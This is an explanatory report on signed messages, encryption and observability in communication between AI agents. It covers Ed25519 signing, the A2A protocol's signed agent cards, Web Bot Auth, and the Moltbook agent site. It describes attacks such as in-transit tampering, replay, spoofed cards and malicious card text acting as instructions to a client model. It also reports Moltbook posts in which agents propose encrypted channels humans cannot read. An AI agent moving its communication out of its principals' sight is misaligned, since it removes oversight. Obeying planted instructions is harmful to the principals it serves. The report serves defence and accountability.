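# Signed messages and human observation in communication between AI agents

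## How agents exchange messages and what a signature proves

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software over several steps, such as searching the web, running code, buying things, and sending and receiving messages. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. Agents increasingly send requests, data and instructions to other agents, both within and between companies. When something goes wrong, somebody has to find out which agent sent what, and on whose behalf. Digital signatures and observation can both help. A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. It lets others check whose key signed the message and whether anyone has altered the message since. Observation means that people, or monitoring programs working for them, read what the agents write.

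*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats both communication between agents and oversight of them as shared infrastructure. Much safety research tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it, while this paper considers what has to exist outside the agents. It draws a comparison with road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. The infrastructure it describes includes identity binding (tying an agent or its actions to a legal person), oversight layers (a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, plus a way for someone to step in) and inter-agent communication (the rules for messages and the systems that carry them). These differ in how much they depend on other people. An oversight layer is useful to the first company that installs one, but an agent's ID is of little use until counterparties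 recognise it, and a messaging protocol is of no use until both sides adopt it. Signatures have the same limitation, since a recipient gains nothing from them without knowing the sender's key and checking the signature.

### The path of a message

Suppose agent A works for a company that needs a meeting room, and agent B takes bookings for a hotel. A's language model writes the request "reserve the room for 120 dollars". The software around the model wraps this text in an envelope, usually in JSON (a text format made of named fields), adds B's address and sends it over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. B's software opens the envelope and passes the contents to B's model, whose output determines what B does next. B may answer at once, or work on the task and report back later.

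Agents that exchange messages have to follow the same protocol, a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages. Such protocols predate language models. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two languages, KQML in the early 1990s and FIPA-ACL in 2000, which labelled every message by the kind of act it performed, such as asking, telling or refusing. Neither was widely adopted in industry. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol, which connects a model to tools and data, in November 2024. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol followed in March 2025 and Google's Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025. Under Google's protocol, each agent has a published description that its publisher can sign.

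*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols and reports that no universally accepted standard has emerged. Every agent-to-agent protocol in the sample carries free text and structured data together. This matters for oversight because a simple program can compare a field that reads "amount: 120" with a spending limit, while free text needs a human or machine reader that understands it.

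A's message may also pass through an intermediary. *LLM-X* (2026) describes an exchange for personal agents in which a gateway checks each message against a fixed template before delivery, and logs provide an audit trail. Such a gateway can reject a booking request that lacks an amount, but it cannot check whether the company wants the room. Evidence for the design is limited so far. *CoordX Types* (2026), a paper on a rival approach, points out that the tests of LLM-X involved 5 to 12 agents, all of them Python programs that did not use a real language model.

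A person could read the booking request in three places. A's operator may keep a transcript of A's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The company that runs the gateway may keep logs, and B's operator may keep its own transcript. Each record covers a different part of the exchange, and the hotel ordinarily won't see why A asked for the room. If A runs on its owner's computer, no intermediary can monitor its activities, and Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from the agents and people who dealt with it could help fill the gap. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) rates systems with fixed message paths as easier to audit than open conversation between agents, although fixed paths do not stop a corrupted message from spreading.

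### Transport encryption and end-to-end encryption

The usual protection for web traffic is TLS, which encrypts the connection between two machines. But its guarantees cover only a single connection, and a message may pass through several on its way to the recipient, as Backman, Richer and Sporny explain in *HTTP Message Signatures*, an internet standard for signing web messages. The machine joining two connections decrypts the message and encrypts it again. So TLS stops an eavesdropper on the office network from reading the message, but the gateway between A and B can read "120 dollars" in plain text. The gateway could also change the amount to "1,200 dollars", and B would receive the altered request over a valid encrypted connection.

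In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) let an adversary rewrite messages in transit between undefended agents. In systems built with AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together, the tampering succeeded on every task in two sets of programming problems. In CAMEL, another framework, it succeeded on between 1.4% and 89.8% of multiple-choice questions, depending on how the agents were connected. The researchers had to rebuild the attack from a published description, and they treat the absolute numbers as indicative only.

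With end-to-end encryption, only A and B can decrypt their messages, so the gateway carries data it cannot read. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) lists this encryption as a feature of the Agent Network Protocol, a design for agents that find and contact one another without a central platform. Metadata is still visible at the gateway: which endpoints are communicating, when, and how large the messages are. But a monitor at the gateway can no longer read the messages, so anyone who wants to observe the conversation has to do so at one of the endpoints or get a copy from one.

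Encryption and signing are separate tools. Backman and colleagues warn that a signature doesn't hide any of the message, and they recommend using TLS alongside it. B can't tell from encryption alone who wrote a message, because anyone who knows B's public encryption key can encrypt one to B.

### Hashes, keys and the signature itself

Signatures build on hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second message that matches a given digest. A digest alone doesn't authenticate a message, because the gateway that changes 120 to 1,200 can compute a new digest for the new text. Authentication requires a calculation that uses a secret the gateway doesn't have.

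In a signature scheme, the secret is a private key that the sender keeps, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies a widely used scheme, Ed25519, in detail. The private key is 32 random bytes, the public key is 32 bytes, and the signature is 64 bytes however long the message is. The scheme uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. G is a fixed, publicly known point on the curve, and kG is the sum of k copies of G. The multiples of G repeat after L steps, where L is a fixed prime a little over 2^252. H is the hash function SHA-512.

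1. A's software hashes the private key. One half of the output, after small adjustments, becomes a secret number s. The other half is a secret string t. The public key is the point P = sG.
2. To sign a message M, the software computes r = H(t, M) and the point R = rG. It then computes h = H(R, P, M), and finally S = (r + h × s) mod L. The signature is the pair R and S.
3. To verify, B's software computes h afresh from R, P and the message that actually arrived, and checks whether SG = R + hP. (The specification multiplies both sides by 8, which makes no difference to the idea.)

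For an honest message the two sides agree, because SG = (r + hs)G = rG + h(sG) = R + hP.

An example with small numbers shows how B detects a changed message. Let L be 101, s be 7 and r be 20, and suppose the hash for "reserve the room for 120 dollars" is 5. Then S = 20 + 5 × 7 = 55. B compares 55G with 20G + 5 × 7G, which is also 55G, and accepts. Now suppose the gateway changes 120 to 1,200, which changes the hash to, say, 9. The right-hand side becomes 20G + 63G = 83G, but the left-hand side is still 55G, so B rejects the request. To repair the signature, the gateway would have to work out 83, which requires r and s, and it knows those only as the points R and P. With 76-digit numbers, no foreseeable conventional computer could recover s from P. Picking a new R doesn't help either, since h also depends on R. Josefsson and Liusvaara note that a sufficiently large quantum computer would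 break the scheme, which is a concern if signed records are meant to serve as evidence decades from now.

Checking a signature takes only the public key, so the hotel can show the signed request to an auditor or a court, and they can verify it themselves. Backman and colleagues also allow message authentication codes, in which both sides hold the same secret. Such a code shows B that the message came from A, but it can't prove this to an outsider, because B could have made the code too. A bearer token, a credential that admits whoever presents it, is weaker still as proof to an outsider. An LLM-X gateway checks a bearer token when a message arrives, and *CoordX Types* notes that the LLM-X paper describes no signature on the message itself. The gateway can then identify the account that connected, but B has to trust the gateway for the rest.

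### Signing the same bytes

Hash functions work on exact bytes, and software can change a message's bytes without changing its meaning. A's program might write `{"item": "room", "amount": 120.00}`, and a gateway that reads and rewrites the envelope might send on `{"amount":120,"item":"room"}`. The digest would be different, so a legitimate message would fail verification.

The remedy is for both sides to convert the data to a canonical form, one fixed way of writing it, before they hash it. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. It removes white space between elements, sorts the fields by name, and writes every number in a single way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 120.00 becomes 120. Both versions of the booking become `{"amount":120,"item":"room"}`. Text inside quotation marks keeps its exact characters, so an intermediary that deletes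 a stray space from A's sentence breaks the signature even though the change is harmless.

With HTTP message signatures, the signer instead chooses which parts of a web message the signature covers, so that gateways can still change the parts they normally change. Anyone can alter the uncovered parts without detection. To cover the body, the sender puts a digest of it in a header field and signs that field. The recipient must then check the signature against the field and the field against the body that arrived. If B's software skips the second check, someone can change "120 dollars" in the body to "1,200 dollars" and leave the digest untouched, and B will accept the message.

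Software can also skip verification, perhaps because a developer switched it off during debugging and forgot to turn it back on. Tests that use only valid messages won't reveal this, because those messages are accepted whether or not the software verifies them. Backman and colleagues advise testing with invalid signatures too.

### What passes verification anyway

Even if B does everything right, several things can go wrong with the booking, and the signature will be valid in each case.

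Someone who captured A's request on Monday can send it again on Tuesday, which is called a replay. The bytes are the same, so the equation still holds, and B reserves the room twice, for 240 dollars in all. To prevent this, A includes a nonce (a value it will never use again), a creation time and an expiry time in the signed part, and B keeps a list of the nonces it has seen. Sequence numbers can serve a similar purpose. B has to keep these records itself because checking one message in isolation can't show that it is the second copy.

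A thief with A's private key can sign "reserve the room for 1,200 dollars", and B will accept the signature because it is mathematically valid. Once A's company notices the theft, it can revoke the key, but B has to be told, and requests from the days between the theft and that notice remain doubtful. The signer sets the creation time in a signature, so it cannot prove whether a request was signed before or after the theft.

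Key theft is a particular worry with agents. Lun and colleagues describe agent systems as prone to leaking what they hold in context, and consider issuing, storing and replacing private keys a serious burden across many organisations. They propose a method without keys, in which the sender transmits the message over five routes and the recipient accepts the version that a majority of them deliver. In their tests, this stopped all tampering as long as the adversary controlled fewer than half the routes. The design almost guarantees that result, and because the test routes shared one backend, the tests don't show whether real-world routes would be independent. They also did not compare the method with signatures in an experiment. For a booking that may end in a dispute, signatures look like the better choice only if the keys stay out of the agent's reach.

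Unlike agreement among routes, a signature gives the hotel evidence it can show a court, provided the key is kept where the agent cannot leak it.

A can also sign a false or unwanted request even when nobody has stolen its key. Its model might have misread an email and requested a room the company never needed, or somebody might have planted text that manipulated the model. The request is still authentic. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* warns that other agents may accept a compromised agent's errors as truth, and a valid signature gives them another reason to do so. A signature also doesn't prove that A had permission to make the request. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, a guide page that takes its list of principles from a software consultancy, separates authentication, which establishes who an agent is, from authorisation, which determines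 what it may do. If A's company set a limit of 100 dollars, A's signature on a request for 120 dollars would still be valid.

Verifying signatures doesn't show whether messages are missing from a record. Suppose A cancelled the room, but the cancellation is missing from the hotel's records. There is then no message to verify. Numbering the messages helps a little, because a record that runs 1, 2, 4 has an obvious gap. But numbering won't reveal that the last message is gone, or that A and B also talked somewhere else. Whether the record is complete depends on how people keep it. An append-only public log, for example, exposes later deletions, but it contains only the messages that somebody added.

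### From a key to a responsible person

Anyone can make a key pair in a moment. A stranger could sign the booking with a new key, and the signature would be valid for that key, so B has to know beforehand which keys to accept. Even then, B can tell only which key signed the booking, not who will pay for it.

Agents are not legal entities. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The link may lead to more than one party, such as the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them. Chan and colleagues compare the link to a licence plate, and it need not be public. They also warn that collecting identities creates data that can leak, and that less anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers.

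Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) developed the licence plate idea into a more concrete proposal after a workshop in August 2026. An agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier. The hotel would see only the identifier, but could ask the registry to trace it to a legal person if needed. This is still a plan, and they say that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents is lacking. They also raise a problem that licence plates never had, which is that people can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another. If a copy of A also has A's key, both agents sign with the same key and B cannot tell them apart.

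### Six questions for any exchange

The room booking leaves six things to ask about any traffic between agents:

1. Whose key signed the message?
2. Did anyone alter it?
3. Is it fresh, or a replay?
4. Is the record complete?
5. Who can read it?
6. Do those readers understand it?

A signature shows who signed a message and whether the parts it covers have been changed. A recipient who keeps track of nonces can also detect a replayed message. Whether a human observer can see and understand the message depends on where the records are and who looks at them. It is easy to overlook that a message in plain English can still be unclear. "Reserve the room for 120 dollars" is easy to understand, but "same terms as last time" tells an observer very little without the earlier exchange. Chan and colleagues also expect people to ignore an oversight layer's warnings if they are too frequent or complicated,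 and to trust automated systems more than they should. They left open how to ensure, beyond encryption, that a message between agents carries no hidden content.

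## Moltbook and public messages without proof of authorship

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. The home page told human visitors that they were "welcome to observe", and anyone could read the posts, which were in ordinary language. Within days, screenshots of posts proposing that agents talk where people could not read their messages had spread widely, but readers had no good way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

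### Accounts and owners

Matt Schlicht created Moltbook and built it around OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. A few days after the launch, Willison (2026) described the sign-up process in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The owner sent the agent a link to a file of instructions, which the agent followed to register with the site and send its owner a claim link. The owner then posted a tweet to verify ownership. The instructions also included returning every four hours or more to fetch another file from the site and follow it. So both the site's operator and the agents' owners influenced what agents did there.

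Each agent received an access token when it registered, and its software had to present the token with every post. The token showed that the sender had that agent's credential, and the tweet showed that somebody with an X account had claimed the agent. But an owner could type a post by hand and send it with the token, and the site would publish it under the agent's name. A Wired reporter found it easy to pose as a bot with help from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*.

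Most accounts have never completed the tweet verification step. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a data analysis in the Brazilian magazine Exame, found that the site listed 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October 2026, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were verified and linked to a person.

### The exposed database

Even the link between a token and its agent failed in the first week. On 31 January researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it contained 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The conversations were unencrypted, and some contained passwords to other services, including OpenAI access keys.

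Outsiders could therefore post as any agent, including the best-known ones, read its private messages, and edit public posts. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive data but still let them edit posts, which the Wiz researchers proved by changing the text of a live post. Schlicht's team finished the repair at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently. Any post from before the repair could have been forged or altered without looking different from a genuine one.

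The database also listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Wiz concluded that the site was largely people operating fleets of bots. The ratio shows that accounts were easy to create, but it is weaker evidence of who wrote the posts, because an owner with 88 agents might have left all of them running unattended.

### Attempts to separate agents from people

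*The Moltbook Illusion*, a preprint by Li (2026), tries to distinguish autonomous posts from human-prompted ones by their timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li measured the variation in these intervals with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. If an account makes five posts with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours and the coefficient is about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

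The data covered 226,938 posts, 447,043 comments and 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks. The method required an agent to have posted at least five times, which excluded 82% of agents and left 9,838. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, including machine consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. None of these accounts posted at regular intervals.

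These percentages are uncertain because the timing of posts is weak evidence of whether a person was involved. An agent can wake every four hours but post only when it finds something to answer, so its posts can be irregular even when nobody prompts it. A simple program can also publish a person's advertisements exactly on the hour. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, and neither the content of posts nor the characteristics of owners' accounts matched the timing groups.

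That leaves an outage as the main check. The site went offline after the breach and reset every agent's token. When it returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, against 36.9% overall. Li takes this as evidence that human-operated agents came back first, but elsewhere attributes a rise in regular posters after the restart to scheduled agents coming back first. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, though the reported times are about 68 hours apart. Li makes a good case that people had a large part in Moltbook's most famous posts, but the study's percentages are not a reliable count of human authors.

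*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected 61 days of Moltbook activity and states that its data could not separate autonomous agents from ones that people directed or operated. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts on the premise that only AI agents populate the site, and its findings about how AI agents behave in groups depend on that premise.

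An agent and its owner can also both contribute to a post. In *When Agents Talk*, a study of 228,684 posts, 10a Labs (2026) pointed out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner might write "you care deeply about privacy for AI agents" in such a file and then leave the agent alone for a month. The model would write every sentence it posted on the subject, but the owner would have chosen the position.

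### The posts about private channels

The posts that alarmed people most were about communication that humans could not read. One, reported in The Blaze's *AI chatbots are creating private spaces where 'our humans' can't see* (2026), complained that agents' conversations on Moltbook were a performance for their owners, the site and anyone else watching. It proposed encrypted messages between agents that neither the server nor any human could read unless the agents shared them, and invited other agents to try the system. An agent called Pablo wanted a channel that people couldn't read for a more practical reason, which was to coordinate without having to make its messages understandable to observers who didn't need to be involved.

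Some replies were sceptical. Lemonade answered that a human with the same tools could decode anything an agent could. That is a fair objection to a private code. Encryption with a secret key is stronger, but an owner who controls the agent's computer could still read the messages there. Pumpkin objected to the idea itself: "Do we need to hide? The conversations we have here are not secrets." Another account, AgentComms, announced a relay service for direct messages between agents, but a human YouTuber managed to sign up.

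Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes him linking two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and saying that the third showed a post that did not exist.

A less clear-cut case is eudaemon_0, one of the site's most prolific agents, with 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days. It wrote mostly about how agents could trust one another, and warned that the files defining their identities were "in the open". It was also working for its user on a security tool for communication between agents, as *Autoreflection* (2026) describes. Even if the agent wrote all of this without prompting, its preoccupation with secure messaging could have come from that assignment. It claimed to have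 had a "private conversation" with another agent. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thought the most likely explanation was that the other agent had agreed to use eudaemon_0's own messaging app.

A post asking for privacy from humans might be an advertisement, an owner's instruction, a stranger's forgery or a model's own output. Even a model's own output is weak evidence that the model wants privacy. Fortune (2026) noted that the models had learned from sites such as Reddit, where people constantly suggest moving to private messages, and an agent on a site modelled on Reddit may reproduce the habit. To find out whether agents tend to seek privacy, a researcher would need their instructions and transcripts, which public posts don't provide, and would have to check whether the request recurred when nothing in the instructions suggested it.

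Agents on Moltbook were already sending each other private messages, some containing passwords, and for a time anyone could read them. End-to-end encryption would have protected those messages whether or not any agent wanted to hide from its owner.

### What signed posts would have changed

If every agent had signed its posts with a private key kept on its owner's computer, the site would have needed to store only public keys, and a stolen copy of its database would not have let anyone sign as an agent. Readers could also have detected the change that Wiz made to a live post, but only if they got the public keys from somewhere other than the site. An intruder who can write to the database can replace an agent's public key with their own and sign new posts under the agent's name. Signatures would not have hidden the private messages.

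Signatures would have helped with only one of the three screenshots that Stewart investigated. That screenshot showed a post that didn't exist. If signed posts had been the norm, readers could have asked for the signed original, and nobody could have produced it. The other two screenshots showed posts linked to people marketing apps, and those posts would have passed verification whether a person or a model wrote them. Readers learned more from finding out who owned the accounts than they would have from a signature.

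Signatures would not have stopped the flooding either. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the data, often seconds apart on the same post, and attributed the accounts to a single operator. Such an operator can create a key for each account and sign every comment automatically. Signatures reveal a common operator only if the site ties keys to a person and limits how many each person may have. The same data contains 174,282 comments with no author name, and a rule requiring signatures would at least have attached a key to each.

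Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, explain that a person, a simple script and an AI agent can all hold the same valid credential, so checking it doesn't distinguish between them. They propose a separate test for agents. The applicant has to work through a scenario written in ordinary language over several linked web requests, remembering earlier answers, within a time limit that software can meet and a person can't. Many earlier tests of this kind set puzzles that a ten-line script can solve. The evidence for the new test is preliminary, and its evaluation simulated the human participants from models of human thinking speed instead of testing actual people.

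When Wiz examined Moltbook, the site did not check whether posters were AIs. It later added puzzles that agents must solve, but 10a Labs found that people could still get their own posts through. The check also wrongly suspended eudaemon_0, an account that posted faster than any person could. The site later reinstated the account.

A better test would still show only that an AI was present. An owner can let an agent pass the test and then give it a paragraph to post word for word. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes checking that a language model took part in an interaction, meaning that its output helped to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. An agent that reads its owner's paragraph and decides which community to post it in would meet that definition, even though the owner wrote the whole paragraph.

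### Moltbook under Meta

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI division, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The site was still running in October. In Exame's sample of 24,538 posts from the site's whole history, the share with terms related to consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% in the early phase to 1.1% between June and September, while the share about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%.

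The ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of the posts in the June to September sample, up from 6% in the early phase. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the site's published limit is one post every half hour. By Li's measure they would count as autonomous because their timing is very regular, but regular timing shows only that somebody set a schedule. Exame also found 651 comments in which an agent had apparently published its instructions or a draft along with its reply. Some began with a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment.

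## The Agent2Agent protocol and signed agent descriptions

On Moltbook, every agent had an account with the same site. A company's agent and a hotel's agent usually share no site, so the company's agent has to find the hotel's, learn its address and message format, and decide whether it really belongs to the hotel. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers the first two steps and part of the third.

In June 2025, two months after launching A2A, Google donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. By August, IBM had merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into A2A, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations, which is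 a count of backers, not working agents. In August 2026, the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Google therefore no longer controls the protocol alone.

### Cards, tasks and messages

An A2A exchange has a client, which asks for work, and a server, which does it. In the room booking, the company's agent A is the client and the hotel's agent B is the server. Every server must make available an agent card, a JSON file that names the agent, describes its skills, gives its address and lists the ways to authenticate to it. Clients can usually find the card at a fixed path on the server's web domain. A client doesn't need a card, so the hotel can't necessarily look up A in the same way.

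Agent A first sends a message, which has an ID and one or more parts containing text, files or structured data. Agent B can reply with a message or open a task. A task has its own ID and a state, such as submitted, working, completed or failed. If B needs more information or somebody's permission, it can put the task into a waiting state. B returns results, such as a booking confirmation, as artifacts attached to the task.

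The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents cooperate based on what they declare and send, and don't have to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. The hotel can keep its pricing rules private, and the company doesn't have to reveal that it would have paid 150 dollars. But if B quotes 1,200 dollars, the company sees only the quote and can't tell whether B followed a pricing rule, used a faulty tool or obeyed an instruction that somebody planted. The hotel's staff can still record all of this, since the principle only limits what B has to show A.

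A2A does not sign individual messages. Its specification defines no signature field for messages, tasks or artifacts, and a message's "role" field only shows whether the client or the server sent it. Deployments must encrypt their connections, and the server must authenticate every request, for example with an API key or an access token. B therefore knows whose credential came with the booking, but it has no signature to show an outsider later. Developers can add message signatures through an extension, as a later draft standard does.

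Replay protection is optional too. Every message must have a unique ID, but B doesn't have to use it to recognise duplicates.

### Signing and checking a card

The field for card signatures arrived with version 0.3 in July 2025, and version 1.0 fixed the exact method, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains. The method uses JSON Web Signature, a standard way to package a signature with the details needed to check it. Suppose part of the hotel's card reads:

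`{"name": "Harbour Hotel", "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []}}`

1. The hotel's software removes the signatures field, since a signature can't cover itself, and drops certain fields that hold only default values. It puts the rest into canonical form with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. The part above becomes `{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"name":"Harbour Hotel"}`. A publisher that signs its card must do all of this.
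2. The software writes a short header. It must include the signing algorithm and an ID for the key, and it may include the web address of a file containing the public key.
3. It encodes the header and the canonical card, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result with the hotel's private key. The signature therefore covers the header as well as the card.
4. It adds the encoded header and the signature to the card, and the hotel publishes the card. A card may have several signatures, which lets a publisher bring in a new key before it retires the old one.
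5. A's software fetches the card and uses the ID to find the public key, either at the address in the header or in its own store of trusted keys. It should fetch keys over a secure connection.
6. It rebuilds the canonical text as in step 1 and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address or a skill in the hotel's card, the check fails.

Step 1 removes the empty list of extensions because it is a default value in an optional field, but keeps `"streaming": false` because the hotel set it explicitly, even though false is also the default. The specification's short list of verification steps mentions removing default values but doesn't repeat the exception for explicitly set values. A developer who worked only from that list might remove the streaming field, and A would then reject a genuine card.

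Signing is optional, since a publisher "may" sign its card. A client "should" verify at least one signature before it trusts a card, and in standards language "should" permits exceptions for good reason. A client that verifies a signature must follow steps 5 and 6. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

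Because signing is optional, a missing signature doesn't show whether a card was tampered with. Someone who can alter the hotel's card on its way to A could change the address and delete the signature. If A accepts unsigned cards, it would have no reason to reject this one. To prevent that, the company has to require a signature from any hotel it knows to sign its cards.

### What a valid card signature leaves open

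The signature protects A against changes to the hotel's card, but an impostor can publish a different card with a valid signature. A stranger could register a domain that resembles the hotel's, copy the hotel's card, change the address and sign the new card with their own key. The header would point to a key file on the stranger's domain, and every step of verification would succeed. Ghumare cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on cards that mimic a trusted one and change only the address.

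Signing protects an agent card's integrity, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This description, from Ghumare, is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's, which advertised signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a blog post from a gateway vendor, lists the decisions left to the operator, including which signers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do about revoked keys.

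The company could ask the hotel for its public key when they agree a contract, and accept only that key afterwards. This is harder with a hotel it has never dealt with. A2A has no standard registry of agents, so each company must build or choose its own directory. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a separate project, DNS-AID, that lets agents find and verify one another through the domain name system. DNS-AID could help A find the agent for a known domain, but A would still need to know which domain belongs to the hotel.

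Even the right hotel can publish false claims. Its card might list the skill "books meeting rooms for up to 200 people" when its largest room holds 40. The signature proves that the hotel's key signed the claim, but nobody has to test the skill before signing. In the specification, skills are descriptions of what an agent is likely to do well, made up of names, descriptions, tags and examples with no formal meaning that a program could check. Ghumare also warns that a card's text goes into the client's language model, where a malicious description can act as an instruction. A's software should treat the text with the same caution whether or not the card is signed.

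The card signature also doesn't cover anything B sends later. Suppose B offers the room for 120 dollars and the hotel then charges 1,200. A's log contains an offer of 120 dollars, while the hotel's contains one of 1,200. The card helped A connect to the address the hotel published, and encryption protected the conversation in transit. But neither company has a signed copy of the offer, so a court would have to decide which log to believe.

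The specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but its card-signing rules provide no way to announce that a key has been revoked. A client that stored the hotel's key last month may therefore accept a forged card after the hotel has revoked the key. Fetching the key again would help only if the hotel had removed it from its key file. Clients may also keep copies of the card, because cards rarely change and the specification encourages caching.

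### Web Bot Auth

Agents also visit ordinary websites, which may not support A2A. Web Bot Auth, set out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), lets an agent's operator sign each web request using HTTP message signatures, the standard by Backman and colleagues. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, and at Google. Their main aim is to let a site recognise a returning agent without prior arrangement.

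When A requests the hotel's price page, its software adds three header fields. One contains the signature. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with the key's ID and the signature's creation and expiry times. The third, called Signature-Agent, gives an address where A's operator publishes its public keys. The hotel's server fetches the keys from there, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

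The signature must cover the Signature-Agent entry and either the site's domain or the full address of the page. The agent can also cover the page's path and the request method, which shows whether the request fetches a page or submits something. If the agent covers only the domain, the signature is valid for any request to that site until it expires, so someone who captured the agent's request for a price page could reuse its signature to make a booking. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and covering more of the request limits what a thief could do in that time.

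The signature covers the body of the request only if the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too. Meunier and Major chose not to require this because most automated requests only fetch pages and because requiring a digest would force agents to hold the whole body in memory before sending it.

A2A messages travel in the request body, which a basic Web Bot Auth signature doesn't cover. If A's company added such a signature to its booking request, the hotel could check which operator's key had signed the request, but somebody could still change "120 dollars" to "1,200 dollars" without breaking the signature. If the signature also covered a digest of the body, the hotel could detect the change.

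A valid signature links the request to a key that the operator published at a particular address. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major also ban the shared-secret codes that the underlying standard allows, because they prove nothing to an outsider. There is no revocation mechanism, so if an operator removes a stolen key from its published list, each website may keep accepting the key until its saved copy of the list expires.

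Deployment was partial in 2026. *web-bot-auth*, a blog explainer, said the specifications were due to be submitted for approval by 30 April 2026, but Meunier and Major's protocol was still a working-group draft in September. The explainer also reports that OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent, Operator, and that Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel can verify signatures for the sites they serve.

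Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a trial in which Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. In *What Web Bot Auth Means If You're Already Blocking AI Crawlers*, Kravcenko (2026) reported in May that Google did not yet sign requests from Googlebot, its search crawler. He expected most traffic claiming to come from Google to remain unsigned for at least another year. A website therefore can't treat a missing signature as evidence of an impostor.

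Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request first, check the signature afterwards, and penalize the caller on later visits if the check fails. That may be acceptable for a page that lists prices, but a hotel should check the signature before it confirms a booking.

### What the operators can observe

Each company can keep its own agent's messages and transcript, but neither gets the other's transcript through A2A. The companies therefore have to share records to reconstruct a disputed booking from both sides.

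Live monitoring is fairly easy if the server supports it. Several people or dashboards can subscribe to the same task, and the server must send all of them the same events in the same order. Version 1.0 also added a way to list tasks, so staff could call up every booking in progress that their credentials allow them to see.

The task history is a poor audit record, though. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the server decide which messages to keep, and messages from before the task began may not be among them. If B wrote "the cheapest room is gone, but I can offer one for 120 dollars" before it opened the task, that message might be missing when the company later downloads the history. A client that loses its connection can also miss progress updates. Both companies need their own logs if they want a complete record. The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive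 operations but doesn't require them.

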